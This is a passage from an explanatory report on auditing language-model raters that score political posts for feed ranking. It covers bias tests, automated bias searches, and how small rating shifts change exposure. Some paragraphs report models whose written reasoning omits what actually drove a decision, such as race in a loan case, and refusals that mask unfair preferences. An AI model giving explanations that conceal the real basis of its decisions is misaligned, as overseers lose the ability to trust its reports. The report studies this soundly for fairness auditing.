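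Published audits face the same shortage. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers models that predict patients' risks, estimates that detecting a five-point gap takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroups is that large, and the median has 308 patients. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares a model's judgements of replies to hate speech with people's, separately for each group the hate speech targeted. One comparison uses 16 pairs of replies for immigrants and 28 for Jews.

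An auditor can avoid labelling thousands of posts by seeking out the community's posts directly, which requires knowing who belongs to the community, or by writing matched pairs, which requires knowing which cue to change.

### What tuning leaves behind

Developers tune their models partly in response to audits, which can make the remaining biases harder to see. Törnberg argues that an auditor will easily notice when "Lakisha" scores lower than "Emily" on the same text, but may not recognise a pattern linked to dialect. Developers would then correct the name bias and leave the dialect bias in place. An audit of only how hireable the model rates people with minority names would show no disadvantage, or even a small preference for them, and could make the whole system seem fair.

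*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a model can pass direct tests of bias and fail indirect ones. GPT-4 did well on three standard bias tests. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time on questions that lacked the information needed for an answer.

Bai and colleagues then adapted a test that psychologists use on people. The prompt gives the model two group words, such as "black" and "white", and a shuffled list of other words, and asks it to write one of the group words next to each. With pleasant and unpleasant words on the list, the score is

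bias = (pleasant share of the words paired with "white") + (unpleasant share of the words paired with "black") − 1.

An even split of the words gives a bias score of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which gives the maximum score of 1. Across eight tuned models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

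They also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when asked to assign a married couple, Julia and Ben, to lead workshops on weddings and management, it was more likely to give Ben the management workshop. GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias in such answers when asked to moderate them, so a platform can't rely on a rater to detect its own bias.

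The word test may overstate the bias that would appear in a feed. "Black" and "white" are also colours with associations of their own, and the bias was smaller when the prompt used African names. The test also forces a choice between two groups, whereas a rater usually scores one post at a time. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person alone than when it compared two. If that holds for posts, asking a model to choose the best ten from a batch, as Pagan and colleagues did, would carry a greater risk of bias than scoring each post separately.

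The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found similar gaps. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method and found no bias in models' answers to direct questions, but the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender". Pan, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *What's Not Said Still Hurts*, tested six models and found less bias when a text named a group than when the context only hinted at one. Allowing a model to reason before answering reduces this kind of bias in some cases, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). A platform that rates millions of posts may not want to pay for the extra reasoning.

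Refusals can also hide bias, because many tests count a model's refusal to answer as fair. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity so that they refused less often, and found unfair preferences that the refusals had concealed. A rater might refuse to compare two groups in an audit and still score their members' posts differently.

This fits Törnberg's argument but doesn't prove it, because Bai and colleagues also tested only finished models. Training a model to ignore names might also make it less sensitive to some untested cues.

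### Tests of models no longer in use

Each audit result applies to one model used with one codebook. Bai and colleagues finished their main tests in May 2024 and published the results in February 2025, and newer models have since replaced all eight they tested. A platform can change models faster than that, as Meta did when it told staff to move from Gemini to Muse Spark.

Once an auditor has written a set of matched pairs, running it on a new model takes little time or money, so a platform can keep track of known biases. But the pairs contain only cues that somebody has already named, and the new model may have biases that the old one lacked, even if its overall score is better. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that GPT-4 Turbo raised fewer false alarms than older or smaller models, but that its false alarms were more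 strongly linked to particular topics.

### Having a model propose the biases

A language model might suggest cues that people have missed. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole search, from suggesting a bias to testing for it. They looked for unverbalised biases, which change a model's decision but aren't cited as justification in its written reasoning.

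In one example, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a loan. When the application identified him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 described the income as "exceptionally high for a janitor", flagged possible fraud and rejected the loan. When the application identified him as African American, the model described the same income as a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Neither explanation mentioned race, so a person who read only one would not see that race had affected the decision.

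The search first sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. A separate language model receives these 30 texts, but not the decisions, and proposes concepts that might sway a decision. For each concept, it also writes instructions for adding the concept to a text and for removing it.

Another model follows these instructions to create two versions of each application, for instance one in formal and one in casual language. A quality check drops concepts whose two versions also differ in other ways. It removed 42% of the candidate concepts. The model being tested then makes a decision on each version.

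McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose the decision changes for 100 of 1,000 applications, with 65 loans approved only in the formal version and 35 only in the casual one. The effect is (65 − 35) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The test statistic is (65 − 35)² / 100 = 9, and chance would produce a result at least that large about 0.3% of the time.

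That would be convincing if formality were the only concept tested, but someone who tests 100 concepts at the 5% level should expect about five false discoveries. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of concepts, so the threshold for 100 concepts is 0.05%. The split of 65 to 35 fails this stricter test, whereas 70 to 30 would pass. To save money, the search starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages, dropping concepts that have little chance of reaching the threshold.

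Finally, another language model checks whether the written reasoning cites the concept as a reason. If more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed cite it, the concept doesn't count as unverbalised and the search discards it. A similar check on the original applications removes many concepts before the paired tests begin.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. Three were Google's (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B), and the others were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The biases they report shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, 3.4 on average. Some were familiar, such as the gender biases, which all favoured women, and the racial or ethnic biases, which all favoured minorities. Three others had not come up in earlier manual work on these tasks.

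| What the model favoured | Task | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B: 4.0 |
| Correct English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B: 3.5; Gemma 3 27B: 4.8; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B: 3.3; Gemma 3 27B: 4.4 |

The job description in the hiring task didn't mention Spanish. In a small follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish to a résumé raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by at most 2.5. This suggests the models were responding partly to ethnicity, not just language skills, although none of these results passed the strict threshold.

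These results give Törnberg's argument some indirect support. The biases linked to names and stated identities favoured the groups that developers have most reason to protect, whereas those linked to writing style worked against people who write casually or make grammatical mistakes. Arcuschin and colleagues also suspect that safety training overcorrected for gender and race, but have no direct evidence.

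### What an automated search can miss

There is good reason for optimism, because the method found the Spanish fluency bias without anyone having to list it in advance or label thousands of applications by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on a model they had secretly instructed to be biased. It found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction of all 34 right.

But the hidden biases came from the list of concepts the search had already proposed. The result of 34 out of 40 therefore measures how well the method confirms a bias once it has been proposed. It doesn't show how many biases the proposing model would never suggest, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge as the method's basic limit.

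Part of the problem is the small sample. If the 30 texts were chosen at random, a feature found in 5% of posts would be missing from all of them about 21% of the time, and a feature found in 1% would be missing about 74% of the time. Choosing texts to represent clusters could make such misses more or less likely, depending on whether a community's posts form their own cluster. A larger sample would help and require few extra resources. With 300 random posts, the chance of missing the 1% feature falls to about 5%.

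The proposing model still has to identify the feature. Suppose the sample includes "Nobody leaves that courthouse until every vote is counted." If the model's training data contains such phrases mainly in threats, it would probably propose "threatening language" as the concept, and might never propose that people in the town announce sit-ins this way. The proposer would then miss the same meaning that the rater missed. Using a proposer from another company might not solve this, since models from different companies shared a bias against AAE in Törnberg's experiment.

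The model that writes the paired versions must also be proficient in the community's language. A small model that Malik and colleagues used to rewrite sentences in other dialects sometimes changed the meaning.

The strict threshold also hides smaller effects. With 1,600 pairs, a threshold of 0.1% and decisions that change in a fifth of the pairs, the method can reliably detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan search five times on one model, it found a gender bias every time but a bias linked to minority ethnicity only twice. A single search that finds no bias therefore does not show that the model is unbiased.

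A platform should keep the results for biases the model mentions in its reasoning, although it makes sense to discard them when studying hidden reasons. An author loses just as much exposure whether or not the rater mentions the bias. In the hiring task, correct English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any of the unverbalised biases, but the search left it out of the main results because the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Many raters return only a number or a yes, as the one in Piccardi and colleagues' field experiment did, so there is no reasoning to check.

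Results from one task are a poor guide to results in another. Neither the preference for Spanish in hiring nor the preference for formality in loan decisions reached significance in the other task. To learn about bias in ratings of anti-democratic content, an auditor would have to run the search on real posts with the platform's own codebook. Arcuschin and colleagues say that a toxicity score or another measurement could replace the yes-or-no decision, but they did not test this.

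### Searches closer to moderation

Language models that grade other models' answers have a job more like a rater's. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for unknown biases in seven such graders. Their method starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse of two answers to exploit one of these biases, and the grader chooses between the two answers. When the grader chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice at greater length, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanations. The method then tests each candidate bias on questions with known answers and keeps those that raise the grader's error rate.

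Lai and colleagues reported between 14 and 48 biases per grader, including a preference for new or unusual information. These numbers are probably too high, because they counted any bias that increased errors at all, and some increases will be due to chance. The method is also hard to apply to posts, because it needs answers that are objectively right or wrong, and communities disagree about many posts. In addition, the two biases they give as examples concern the style of an answer rather than its author.

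Wang and colleagues applied a partly automated search to moderation. They collected short news comments that a model had flagged as toxic, but that human labellers considered harmless and that contained no offensive words. They then prompted the same model to describe who would be most likely to write each comment, and in what situation. Most of the candidate topics were extracted by software from these descriptions. Wang and colleagues added eight more on race, gender and politics.

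For each topic, Wang and colleagues measured whether the scene was closer to the topic than the comment had been. The topic's index is the share of scenes that were closer minus the share that were farther away. If 70% of scenes moved towards politics and 30% moved away from it, the index is 0.4. They then subtracted the same index for harmless comments that the model had correctly not flagged. A positive difference means the topic is linked to the false alarms in particular.

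Debate, conspiracy and politics had some of the largest differences in all three models tested. The scenes that the models wrote for wrongly flagged comments also included Republicans more often than Democrats, and women more often than men. These scenes don't prove what caused a flag, because a model can produce a scene unrelated to its decision. Wang and colleagues therefore put topic cues in front of comments, and the rate of false alarms changed. This is more direct evidence of what causes a flag, and it is relevant to anti-democratic ratings because nearly all the posts rated are political.

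Starting from a model's actual errors avoids one weakness of Arcuschin and colleagues' search, which never shows the proposing model a decision. But it depends on human labels to identify the errors. If the labellers also considered "nobody leaves" a threat, the post would not count as a false alarm, and the method would never examine it. Because the method looks for topics, it could also miss a bias linked to grammar or rhythm.

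Automated searches are faster than human labelling. If three people each spent a minute on every one of 7,800 posts, they would need 390 hours in total, and the platform might have changed its model by the time they finished. A platform could run an automated search on a new model before using it. The search would probably find biases linked to features that are common in the posts and that a capable model can name. It would be more likely to miss biases linked to a small community's own expressions.

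People from the community could fill some of that gap, because Arcuschin and colleagues' software also accepts concepts that people propose. Residents of the courthouse town could list phrases that outsiders tend to misunderstand, and an auditor could test them without waiting for thousands of labels. But the list would not include a slogan that first spread during a disputed count, so the auditor would have to search again while the count was still going on.

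## How far a bias in ratings moves a ranking

While auditors search for a bias, the platform keeps ranking posts with the biased ratings. The harm depends on how large the bias is and how the feed uses the score. A shift in ratings too small to noticeably change the agreement statistics can double the flags a community receives, yet have almost no effect in a feed designed differently.

### A small shift at a strict cutoff

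A simple model separates the parts of a rating:

score = true level + group shift + noise.

The true level is how hostile the post is according to the platform's codebook. The noise is random error that differs from post to post. The group shift is a fixed amount that the rater adds to the score of every post from one community. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) uses a model of much the same form to study hiring panels, peer review and groups of language-model judges.

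Suppose people in the courthouse town post the same mix of friendly, angry and hostile things as everyone else, and scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose also that the rater scores the town's posts 0.3 standard deviations too high. A bias this large is realistic, because the average gap in toxicity labels that Törnberg found for African American English (AAE) corresponds to a shift of about 0.29 standard deviations if the share of posts labeled toxic rises from 20% to 29%.

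The platform sets the cutoff 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of everyone else's posts, so that it flags 10% of them. The town's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher, which puts the cutoff 0.98 above the town's average, and 16.3% of the town's posts exceed the cutoff. The table shows the results for other cutoffs, and for a rater that scores the town's posts 0.3 too low.

| Everyone else's posts flagged | Town's posts flagged, scored 0.3 too high | Town's posts flagged, scored 0.3 too low |
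|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 16.3% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.03% |

The same shift has a larger relative effect when the cutoff is stricter. The town gets 1.2 times as many flags as everyone else at the 50% cutoff and 2.6 times as many at the 0.1% cutoff, because a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from the centre. Platforms usually want to flag only the worst few posts, so they set cutoffs where a small shift has the largest relative effect.

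Some of the town's extra flags are correct. Suppose the most hostile 10% of posts in each community deserve a flag, and the rater's scores correlate at .75 with the true levels of hostility. With the cutoff at 10%, the rater wrongly flags about 5% of everyone else's harmless posts and 11% of the town's. It also misses 49% of everyone else's hostile posts but only 33% of the town's. The bias therefore gives some benefit to residents whose neighbours abuse them, but it harms residents who are merely blunt because more of their harmless posts are flagged.

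An overall test would hardly detect any of this. If the town writes a share p of all posts and the shift is d standard deviations, a correlation of r falls to

r / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²).

With r = .750, p = 0.05 and d = 0.3, the correlation falls to about .748. In a test of 200 posts, the number Jia and colleagues used, chance typically moves a correlation of this size by about .03, fifteen times as much. Even if the town wrote half of all posts, the correlation would fall only to .742.

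A rater can also flag one community too often without any shift in that community's average score. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that when a selector's estimates are noisier for one group and fewer than half of all candidates pass, that group gets more than its share of places. A rater that often misread the town's posts, some as more hostile than they are and others as milder, would have this effect. If the noise in the town's scores had twice the usual variance, the 10% cutoff would flag 14.3% of the town's posts and the 1% cutoff would flag 2.6%. The town's average score would still match everyone else's, so an auditor who compared only averages would miss the problem.

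### Eight ratings added together

Jia and colleagues' measure adds up ratings for eight attitudes, so small errors accumulate. Suppose the rater scores the town's posts an average of 0.1 points too high on each attitude, as it would if one post in ten got a 2 instead of a 1. The posts' totals would then be 0.8 points too high on average. GPT-4's totals differed from the human coders' by an average of 1.2 points, so an error of 0.8 for one community would be easy to overlook.

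When ratings are summed, a constant shift adds up while random errors partly cancel. Suppose each of the eight ratings is shifted by 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The total then has a standard deviation of 3. The shift is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations on a single rating, but 0.8 / 3 = 0.27 on the total. If the ratings were uncorrelated, the shift in the total would be 0.57 standard deviations.

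Arbuzov calculates that if twelve judges have biases that correlate at .9, averaging their scores reduces the bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it reduces the noise to 29% of one judge's. The panel's scores are therefore much more consistent than a single judge's, but almost as biased.

Counting yes-or-no answers, as Piccardi and colleagues did in their field experiment on X, can increase a bias further. If each of the eight answers were independent and had a 30% chance of being yes, 19% of posts would get the four yes answers needed to be flagged. If the chance were 35% for one community's posts, 29% of them would be flagged. The attitudes the questions ask about tend to occur together in real posts, so the actual increase would be smaller, but a five-point error on each question could still cause a larger error in the flags.

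### From a score to an audience

A lower score harms an author only if it changes who sees the post. Readers' attention drops quickly down a list, so a small difference in estimated relevance can become a large difference in attention, as *Fair ranking* (2022) explains in a review of the research. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) illustrates this with a list of job seekers in which women receive much less exposure than men, although their relevance scores are only slightly lower.

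Researchers often estimate exposure by giving place r a weight of 1/r. In the invented feed with the recipe and the bus timetable, the courthouse post came fifth, but would have come second if the rater had correctly given it a 0. The mistake reduces its weight from 1/2 to 1/5, a loss of 60%. Another common weight, 1/log₂(r + 1), falls more slowly and gives a loss of 39%. Which weight is more accurate depends on how far people scroll.

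The loss shrinks when the rating has little weight beside predicted engagement. Suppose the final score is the engagement score minus a penalty proportional to the rating, and that the two are unrelated. If q is the spread of the penalties divided by the spread of the engagement scores, the rater's shift of 0.3 becomes a shift of

0.3q / √(1 + q²)

in the final score. The table shows how many of the town's posts then reach the top of the feed.

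| Spread of penalties compared with engagement scores | Shift in final score | Town's posts reaching the top, when 10% of others do | Town's posts reaching the top, when 1% of others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by rating alone | 0.30 | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Equal | 0.21 | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| Half | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| One tenth | 0.03 | 9.5% | 0.9% |

At a weight of one tenth, the town loses about one in twenty of its places in the top 10% to the bias. But a rating with so little weight also does little to reduce hostility in the feed, so a platform can't make the bias harmless this way and keep most of the benefit. The loss may also be larger than the table shows. Hostile posts often attract engagement, and when they do, the penalty partly offsets their high engagement scores. This brings final scores closer together, so the same shift moves a post past more of the others.

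The loss also grows with the number of posts competing for each place. In a feed that ranks by rating alone and shows ten posts, the town loses 24% of its places when there are 20 posts to choose from and about 65% when there are 10,000. A post's place in the list hardly matters to a reader who follows only a few accounts and scrolls to the end, because that reader sees every post.

Finally, the bias does not change the order when every competing post comes from the same community. Arbuzov points out that adding the same amount to all scores leaves a ranking unchanged, although it changes how many posts pass a fixed cutoff. Someone who follows mostly residents of the courthouse town would therefore see nearly the same feed with or without the bias. The town would lose exposure mainly among strangers, whose feeds contain posts from elsewhere, so residents who checked their own feeds might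 well find no sign of a problem.

### What language models picked from real posts

The figures so far come from assumed shifts, but Pagan and colleagues collected top-ten lists that GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked from real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Five of the six prompts asked for posts that were interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or likely to cause debate, and the sixth simply said "Rank these posts." Across all combinations, the models received 540,000 posts and picked 54,000.

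The models favoured polarising posts in almost every combination tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, their picks were more polarising than the full lists by 0.199 on X, 0.103 on Reddit and 0.095 on Bluesky. The few exceptions came from the prompts that asked for general interest or popularity. The preference was strongest with the prompt that asked for debate and second strongest with the prompt that stated no goal. A designer who wants a language model to make a feed less polarising therefore has to tell it what to look for.

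The wording of the prompt had a large effect on toxicity. The picks were more toxic than the lists when the prompt was for engaging posts, and less toxic than the lists when it was for informative posts.

On X, the picks tilted considerably toward left-leaning authors, whose share of the picks was on average 9.0 percentage points higher than their share of the lists. Right-leaning authors' share was 4.2 points lower, and the share of authors with unknown politics was 5.0 points lower. The models picked ten of every 100 posts, so they picked about 15% of posts by left-leaning authors and 9% of posts by right-leaning ones. In the score model, this gap would result from a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, the same size as the invented shift for the courthouse town.

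The tilt depended on what the prompt asked for. It favoured left-leaning authors by 16.7 points when the prompt asked for debate, but was almost zero when the prompt asked for popular posts. Right-leaning authors gained 3.6 points when the prompt asked for engaging posts.

The political result is hard to apply to a working feed for several reasons. The sample from X had only 279 authors. Two models estimated these authors' politics, and if they linked certain topics with the left and the selecting models favoured the same topics, the tilt would partly reflect how the authors were classified. The selecting models received no information about the reader and at most 200 characters of each post. They also chose posts directly, whereas a rater scores each post against a codebook and separate software ranks the posts.

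*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) avoided having to infer people's politics by using 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. It used the same six prompts and similar models. When the models received only text, left-leaning authors were again over-represented, by 3.8 points compared with the posts the models passed over. But right-leaning authors were also over-represented, by 2.6 points, and centrists were under-represented by 4.9.

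This is better evidence than the earlier result, and it suggests instead that the models favour people with strong political views on either side, with a somewhat larger advantage for the left. The claim that language models suppress right-leaning authors depends much more on which sample is used.

In the follow-up, all three models also under-represented Black authors, by between 1.6 and 2.7 points. Black authors made up 8.6% of the total, so a loss of two points is close to a quarter of their share. Authors aged 65 or over gained 3.5 points, while those aged 25 to 34 lost 2.7. The panel was older and more centrist than X's users, so the results may not hold for the whole platform.

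Much of the difference comes from what people write about. When the prompt stated no goal, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts the model picked than among the rest. Such posts made up 15.3% of what the youngest authors wrote and 48.7% of what the oldest wrote, so a model that favours these topics will favour older people even if it has no information about age. When Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical gap between groups shrank by about a third. With these controls, the gap for Black authors remained statistically significant only for Claude.

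Whether a preference for news counts as a bias depends on the task. A model that picks news when asked for informative posts is following its instructions, even if young people lose exposure as a result. But a rater scoring support for partisan violence should score news and diary entries differently only if one contains more of what the codebook describes. These experiments show that text alone can produce unequal exposure, but the gaps may be larger or smaller for ratings of hostility.

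### When a loss of audience feeds back into the ranking

A biased rating could harm an author more over several weeks than on the first day. When fewer people see a post, it gets fewer likes and replies. A system that ranks by engagement may then give the author's next post a lower score, and the author may post less or write differently.

If each round adds a fraction f of what the previous round added, the shift grows from d towards d / (1 − f). A shift of 0.3 grows towards 0.375 if f is 0.2, and towards 0.6 if f is 0.5. In a feed ranked by rating alone, the share of the town's posts that reach the top 10% would fall from 5.7% to 4.9% in the first case and 3.0% in the second. Nobody appears to have measured f for a language-model rating or followed a mistaken rating through the whole loop, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of it.

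Experiments on Reddit support the idea that an early disadvantage can last. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) added votes to posts at random. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11.02% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. The posts were no better or worse than others, so the added vote must have changed how many people saw them, how people judged them, or both.

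By contrast, *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an earlier experiment in which Lev Muchnik and co-authors gave randomly chosen comments an artificial downvote on a site similar to Reddit, and other users made up for it with extra upvotes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) notes that this site ordered comments only by time, whereas Reddit's ranking depends on the score. A lower place in the ranking may therefore do more lasting harm than a visibly low score. This matters for downranking, because readers can't correct a penalty they don't know about.

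A field experiment on a short-video platform offers the best evidence that a ranking system can prolong the effects of a temporary change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead of falling, and part of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking system had learned from the responses that many of these users liked videos of celebrities, and had begun showing them more of those videos.

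They tested a boost, so the result doesn't show that a penalty works the same way in reverse, but their explanation implies that it could. A system that rarely shows a certain kind of post collects little data on how people respond to it, and may never have enough to show that they would have liked it. The courthouse town could then remain less visible for some time after engineers corrected the rater.

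A ranking system that counts likes will favour posts that many people have already seen. X's published formula instead uses the probability that a particular reader will like a post, which can be high even if few people have seen the post. Fewer views would make that estimate less certain, but not necessarily lower.

Language models use engagement counts when they receive them. In the follow-up by Pagan and colleagues, the posts the models picked averaged 2.8 likes when the models received only text, and 7.8 when they also received data on likes and reposts. Most of the gaps between groups widened when the models had both this data and information about the authors' accounts, although the gap for Black authors changed little.

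On Bluesky, authors who have appeared in a feed before tend to rank higher in it. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) compares where copies of the same text, posted by different authors at about the same time, appeared in public feeds. The study found 64,853 sets of copies in 250 feeds. In a third of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. With exposure measured as 1/r, where r is a post's rank, authors with no recorded earlier appearance in a feed received less exposure for the same text. The gap was about 1/16, the exposure of a post in sixteenth place. When the newcomer had more followers than the established author, the newcomer's copy still ranked lower 74% of the time.

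Feedback would produce this pattern, but feeds could also produce it in other ways. The code of most of these feeds is hidden, and some may favour accounts their owners chose. Many of the copies were news headlines or greetings from paired accounts, which are hardly typical of how people write.

The last part of the loop is how authors react to the feedback they get. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, found that LinkedIn users who received more likes, comments and shares were more likely to post again within a week, and that the first few responses made the most difference. They then changed the feed to direct more responses to the people whose posting seemed to depend on them most, and posting increased. This is fairly strong evidence that an audience keeps people posting. It also suggests that downranking would discourage people with small audiences most, since each lost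 response matters more to them.

Feedback may change the style of posts too. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the person expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. Downranking would reduce likes, and the evidence on how people respond to that is mixed. In one of the two samples, people expressed less outrage after a disappointing response, but the other sample showed no reliable change.

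Direct evidence also suggests that quietly hiding posts does little to change how people post. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million Facebook comments to compare people whose comments scored just above and just below an automatic cutoff for violence and incitement. When Facebook deleted a comment and warned its author, the author broke the rules less often afterwards. When Facebook only hid a comment from the default view, the effects on later posting and rule-breaking were small and not statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt that authors quickly adapt to a penalty they haven't been told about. It doesn't rule out a slower effect, because a single hidden comment is a much weaker signal than months of small audiences.

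Some people who post suspect that their posts are being penalised and try to find out why. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 British TikTok users and found that members of marginalised groups often believed the platform had removed or suppressed posts that followed its rules. The paper also cites reports of users testing different wordings to learn what TikTok would suppress. A survey can't establish whether these users were right about the cause, but their beliefs could still affect how they write.

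If people in the courthouse town came to believe that they lost readers by using phrases like "nobody leaves", they might stop using them in public posts. The measured gap in ratings would then shrink even though the rater had not improved, and an auditor who sampled the town's later posts would find fewer examples of the speech that the rater misjudges.

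## How a rater could misjudge anti-democratic speech from one community

Residents who stop writing "nobody leaves" would be reacting to false alarms. A rater that understands a community's language poorly can also miss its anti-democratic posts, the error Jia and colleagues warned about, and that does a different kind of harm.

### What each error does

If someone in the courthouse town urges people to stop the count and the rater doesn't understand the post, it isn't downranked and keeps its full audience. Many of those readers probably live nearby, so downranking protects the town less than it protects other places.

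Missed posts also distort what a platform learns about a community. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 political posts from each of two towns, and 100 posts from each town are anti-democratic. The rater catches 80 of these in the first town but only 40 in the second. Judged by flag counts, the second town would seem to have half as much anti-democratic speech. If the rater also wrongly flags 40 of the second town's harmless posts, both towns have 80 flags and look alike, although half of the second town's flags are wrong and 60 of its anti-democratic posts are still circulating.

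Platforms have missed serious cases of such speech before, mostly without using language models. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the advocacy network APC, describes several. In 2018, a Reuters investigation found at least a thousand Burmese-language Facebook posts attacking Muslims, including the Rohingya. In Sri Lanka, where anti-Muslim riots broke out that year, Facebook had two people to review posts in Sinhala. In 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 ads that contained abuse of Muslims and calls for their elimination, then three more after minor changes. The ads were in English and four Indian languages. Too few reviewers and too little local knowledge explain much of this. A language model might well do better, but its fluency in English is not evidence that it would.

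When a rater wrongly flags legitimate speech, such as angry criticism of an official or a call to protest, the feed ranks it lower. The harm is greater for time-sensitive posts, because a call to meet at the courthouse on Saturday is useless by Sunday. *Contribución al Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta* (2025), a submission by the Latin American digital-rights groups Derechos Digitales and Conectando Derechos, describes a possible example. During protests in Argentina in January 2025, an Instagram user posted a series of images whose Spanish text together formed a critical poem, and the groups call the case censorship. A rater that scored each image separately would judge only fragments of the poem.

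### Four posts that a rater could misread

Suppose the count drags on for a week, and residents of the courthouse town write these four posts.

| Post | What the rater has to know | More likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "If the count goes the wrong way, we're all going fishing again." | After an earlier election, some men threw ballot boxes into the river | Miss |
| "Great news, they've shut another polling place on our side of town. Why not let the mayor count the votes at home?" | The author opposes the closure and means the opposite | False alarm |
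| "This was on the clerk's windscreen: 'Count it our way or your house burns.' Whoever wrote that doesn't speak for us." | The threat is someone else's, and the author condemns it | False alarm |
| "Mañana vamos a dar guerra at the courthouse hasta que cuenten every vote." | "Dar guerra", literally "to give war", means to make a nuisance of oneself | Either |

A newcomer and most raters would think the first post was about weekend plans. It shows none of the signs in Jia and colleagues' codebook, so its total score across the eight attitudes would be 8, the lowest possible.

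A rater that knows the story might still give this post a low score, because Jia and colleagues' prompts require emotion or exaggeration for a 3 on any of the eight attitudes, and the post is calm. The rater might give it a 2 for undemocratic practices and a 2 on each of the three attitudes whose signs include words that weaken trust, for a total of 12. The original courthouse post, which threatens nobody, gets at least 14 if the rater finds exaggeration in it. Labellers from outside the community may also miss the meaning, and a test based on their labels would then not reveal the error.

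The closest evidence on coded language comes from hate speech without slurs or insults, which has no obvious word for a rater to react to. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, one guard model missed 9% of such cases in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written with Latin letters. Judging the fishing post requires knowledge of one town, which is probably harder to find in training text than knowledge of a language. Codes also change quickly. "Let's go Brandon" became a popular insult to Joe Biden in the autumn of 2021, and a model trained that summer would have treated it as encouragement.

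The second post is ironic. A rater that took it literally would find support for an undemocratic practice, because the codebook's first example of one is closing polling stations in areas that support one's opponents. A rater that recognised the irony would still find exaggeration, which is enough for a total of 14. Better comprehension would therefore remove only part of the penalty, because the rest comes from the codebook.

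The Oversight Board (2026) lists a satirical image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz among the political speech that Meta improperly removed. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity service scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attributed this to the mock rudeness that drag queens use among themselves to cope with hostility. Irony can also cause a rater to miss support for violence, for example if it takes "It would be terrible if somebody visited the clerk at home" literally.

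The writer of the third post repeats a threat in order to reject it. Researchers call this counter-speech when the target is hate. The smallest guard model that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged 64% to 66% of harmless counter-speech. A frontier model would probably do much better, because that model is tiny by current standards and its makers built it to screen requests to chatbots.

Even a rater that understands the third post would have difficulty applying the codebook to it. Jia and colleagues score a post by what it would promote in its readers, whatever its author believes, and news of a threat may well make readers more distrustful. The signs of social distance include events that damage communities, so a careful rater could also add points for social distance. The feed would then rank a post by a resident who stood up to intimidation lower and leave the post about fishing in place.

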